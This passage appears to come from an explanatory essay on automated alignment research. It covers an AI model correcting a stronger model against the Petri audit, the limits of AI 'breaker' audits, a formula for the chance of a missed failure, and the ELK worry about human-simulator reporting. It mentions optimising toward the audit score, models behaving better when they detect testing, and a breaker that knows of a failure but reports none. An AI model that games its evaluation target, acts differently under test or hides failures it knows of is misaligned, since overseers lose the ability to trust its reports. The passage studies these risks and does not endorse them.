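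Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 correct an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the corrected model had an alignment score of 65 per cent on Petri, a tool in which an AI system invents scenarios and talks to a model to provoke bad behaviour. The version that Anthropic released scored 72 per cent. Petri was an independent test in the main experiments, but here Sonnet 5 used the Petri score as its target, so a high score is weaker evidence that the model would behave well elsewhere.

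The first version of the study was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title leaves out "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", which fits the results better. Chen and colleagues point out that a failure may have no benchmark because it is new or very rare. They suggest a tool that would turn a few examples of a new failure into an automatic test. This would let a breaker's discovery constrain later proposals, as a counterexample does in CEGIS.

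### When an AI breaker finds nothing

Petri acts as the breaker. When it reports a failure, people can read the conversation and judge whether it is one. An audit that finds no failure is harder to interpret. A thousand random conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs in one in 10,000. Petri's scenarios are not random, so it may find the failure much sooner, or it may never try the kind of situation that triggers it. Its audits in the main experiments lasted at most five turns, while some failures may appear only when an AI system works on a task for days. A model may also behave better if it detects that it is being tested.

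Researchers can measure how good a breaker is by planting failures for it to find, much as Fonseca and colleagues disabled parts of a correct program to test its specification. Suppose the breaker finds a share d of the planted failures, and that before the search a model has probability q of containing a failure. If the breaker finds nothing, the probability is still

q(1 − d) / (q(1 − d) + 1 − q).

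For q = 0.5 and d = 0.9, this is about 9 per cent. For d = 0.1, it is 47 per cent, so finding no counterexample is almost no evidence that none exists. The calculation also assumes that real failures are as easy to find as the planted ones.

That assumption is doubtful for ELK because people can plant only failures they understand. Chen and colleagues cite a related warning by Bowkis and others that automated research is dangerous where people can't judge the results, because errors can go unnoticed. An AI breaker might have the information that the diamond is a fake and still report no problem. If people trained it on failures they could recognise, it may have learned to report what a person would find, as the human simulator does.
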